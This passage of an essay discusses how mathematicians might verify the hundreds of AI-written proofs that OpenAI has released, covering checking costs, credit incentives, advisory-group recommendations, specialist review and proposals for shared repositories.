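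Mathematicians have to check everything that Lean does not. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs without a Lean version. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve. A hypothetical example shows why the failures matter. Suppose the model correctly solves 300 problems, and OpenAI's screening lets through 2 per cent of its failed attempts. If the model tried 600 problems, six of the 306 published results would be false. If it tried 4,000, 74 of the 374 would be false.

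Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse* that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems incomprehensible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the release. It described at least one prominent result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full audit by experts. So a model can object to the work of another model from the same company, but nobody will know whether this objection is correct until experts audit the result.

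The mathematician Robert Lipshitz used a $20-a-month AI subscription to write a paper on knot theory and spent 50 to 100 hours checking and rewriting the proofs, according to *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (Seskir, 2026). About 216 of OpenAI's main results have no Lean version. At Lipshitz's pace, they would take roughly 11,000 to 22,000 hours of human work, or a year of full-time work for six to twelve people. Checking without rewriting might be faster, but Lipshitz had the advantage of knowing his subject and having guided the work from the start.

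Mathematicians have no more incentive to check these proofs than to do other kinds of checking, since confirming an obscure lemma will earn them very little credit. OpenAI also loses less if a proof fails, because it has described the manuscripts as raw research data instead of vouching for them. The usual norm, according to AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), is that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

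### Who should organise the checking?

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) consists of nine mathematicians and physicists who advise AI companies without pay and have no power over the companies' decisions. It collected more than 600 replies from the mathematical community before making its recommendations. It urged companies to disclose their prompts, among other things, but OpenAI did not disclose its own, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

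OpenAI changed its approach for three further results on 26 October. One was a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which puts a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that the three specialists who will coordinate the checking include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999. They are well suited to be critics on Hull's account, since few people have more reason to look for a mistake. At the specialists' request, OpenAI immediately published the proof and a Lean version so that anyone can check them. The specialists also wrote an open letter asking how the field should regulate early access and conflicts of interest, give credit to people who check and explain AI results, and support students.

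The third result is a 1,147-page proof that certain theories in particle physics are mathematically sound. OpenAI is withholding it while five physicists decide what to do, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. This may spare the field a false alarm, but it means that a committee, rather than a public venue, examines the proof first. AGMAI warned in October that companies that pick the people who interpret their results may narrow the community's choices and draw it towards their own priorities.

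In the same month, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss what their profession should do. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends shared repositories and libraries of formal proofs, with subject experts in charge of building them. It treats formal proof as a supplement to ordinary mathematical practice. It also recommends that universities change what they reward and that large collaborations credit everyone who takes part. If departments follow this advice, someone who confirms an obscure lemma will get some recognition for the work.

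Seskir goes further and imagines a shared site for each research topic, where people and AI systems would continually revise an account of what the field knows. Contributors would keep credit for their work, and named editors would be responsible for each change. He cites Longino's 1996 account to argue that criticism needs both a forum and a chance of changing what people accept. He thinks AI companies would be the worst owners of such sites, since one organisation would then control both the strongest models and the place where people assess their output. The scheme is a thought experiment, and Seskir leaves open who would review an account that never stops changing. He also notes that several AI agents repeating one interpretation could make that interpretation look more complete than it is.

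The Association for Human Mathematics, which has 752 members, has urged fellow mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Mathematicians did not ask for this*. Its members may have good reasons to refuse unpaid work on a company's output. But Mahoney's hostile referees were the ones who noticed the misprint, and if the people who most distrust these proofs decline to read them, people who view them more favourably will do the checking.
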